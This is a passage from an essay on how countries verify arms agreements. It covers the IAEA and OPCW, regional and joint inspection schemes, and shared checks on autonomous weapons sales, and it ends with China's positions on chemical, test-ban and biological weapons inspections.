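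**An international inspectorate.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its full membership elects 22 of the 35 countries on its board. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reserves at least 25 of the 41 seats on its council for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and trains chemists from developing countries. Any OPCW member, however small, can demand an inspection of another, and the council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No member used this right in the organisation's first 25 years, probably because a false accusation would embarrass the accuser.

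An inspectorate also gives weaker countries a source of facts that the great powers do not control. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had used the alleged attempt in its case for war.

But an inspectorate's strongest members can still influence it. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil. The IAEA can inspect a nuclear-armed state's civilian sites only if that state has offered them for inspection. Coe and Vaynman add that a third party works only if both rivals trust it to report cheating and keep out spies. An AI inspectorate would also face the difficulty that most people who understand frontier models work for companies in the United States or China.

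Countries can share the work of checking compliance without waiting for a global body. The Future Society proposes that African governments adopt common terms for buying weapons. Sellers would have to declare autonomous functions, show their test results and accept checks at delivery and after every software update. Regional experts would do the checks, and the African Commission on Nuclear Energy is a precedent for sharing such work. Brazil and Argentina have gone further with nuclear sites. Since 1991, each has supplied inspectors to check the other's plants through a joint agency.

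Countries without a weapon can also help design the checks. From 2007 Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, worked on ways to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. They built a detector that shows only a red or green light. Poorer countries can also share in the results, as they do under the test-ban treaty, whose monitoring data is available to all members, including those with no equipment of their own. UNIDIR's new centre on AI and security could host similar work, since all five permanent members of the Security Council fund it, according to an October 2026 Associated Press report.

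Training cannot force a seller to reveal its software, and a country with only one willing supplier has little bargaining power. Common terms would help most when buyers are as large as the African Union, and when Turkish, Chinese and other drone makers are competing for the same sale.

Relying on the large powers to report on themselves and each other costs nothing, but it doesn't let other countries verify anything. It is also the only option for nuclear launch, because no nuclear power will let outsiders examine its command system. Other countries can still ask the powers to publish their rules and confirm each other's statements.

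The approach is much weaker when a power has a reason to mislead or is mistaken. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in Saudi Arabia with American advisers present. The search found none, and the United States refused to apologise.

An agreement on dangerous biology needs an inspectorate, since nearly every country has laboratories and a small country may be the victim. For autonomous weapons, shared tools are a better starting point, because the weapons' buyers can start using them before the makers accept a treaty.

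### What China has said about inspection

China has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and still wants a protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. But its papers on military AI do not offer access to foreign inspectors.

China's record suggests which inspections it would accept. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, it declared that members must not abuse the inspection rules to infringe other countries' sovereignty. In the test-ban talks of 1996, it wanted inspections to require broad approval, and the final text requires 30 votes from a council of 51 to approve one. It also objected to countries using their own intelligence as grounds for an inspection. China evidently prefers inspections approved by a vote of an international body to inspections demanded by a rival, which fits its experience with the *Yinhe*.

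Compliance is harder to check in laboratories. In July 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China said the plan was politically motivated. The audits would not have been arms inspections, but a biological weapons protocol with verification would require similar visits, including some that China had not invited.

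Negotiators could test China's offer by asking whether its protocol would let inspectors visit a laboratory at short notice, and how many votes it would take to send them. They could ask the same questions of the United States, which left the talks on such a protocol in 2001 partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.
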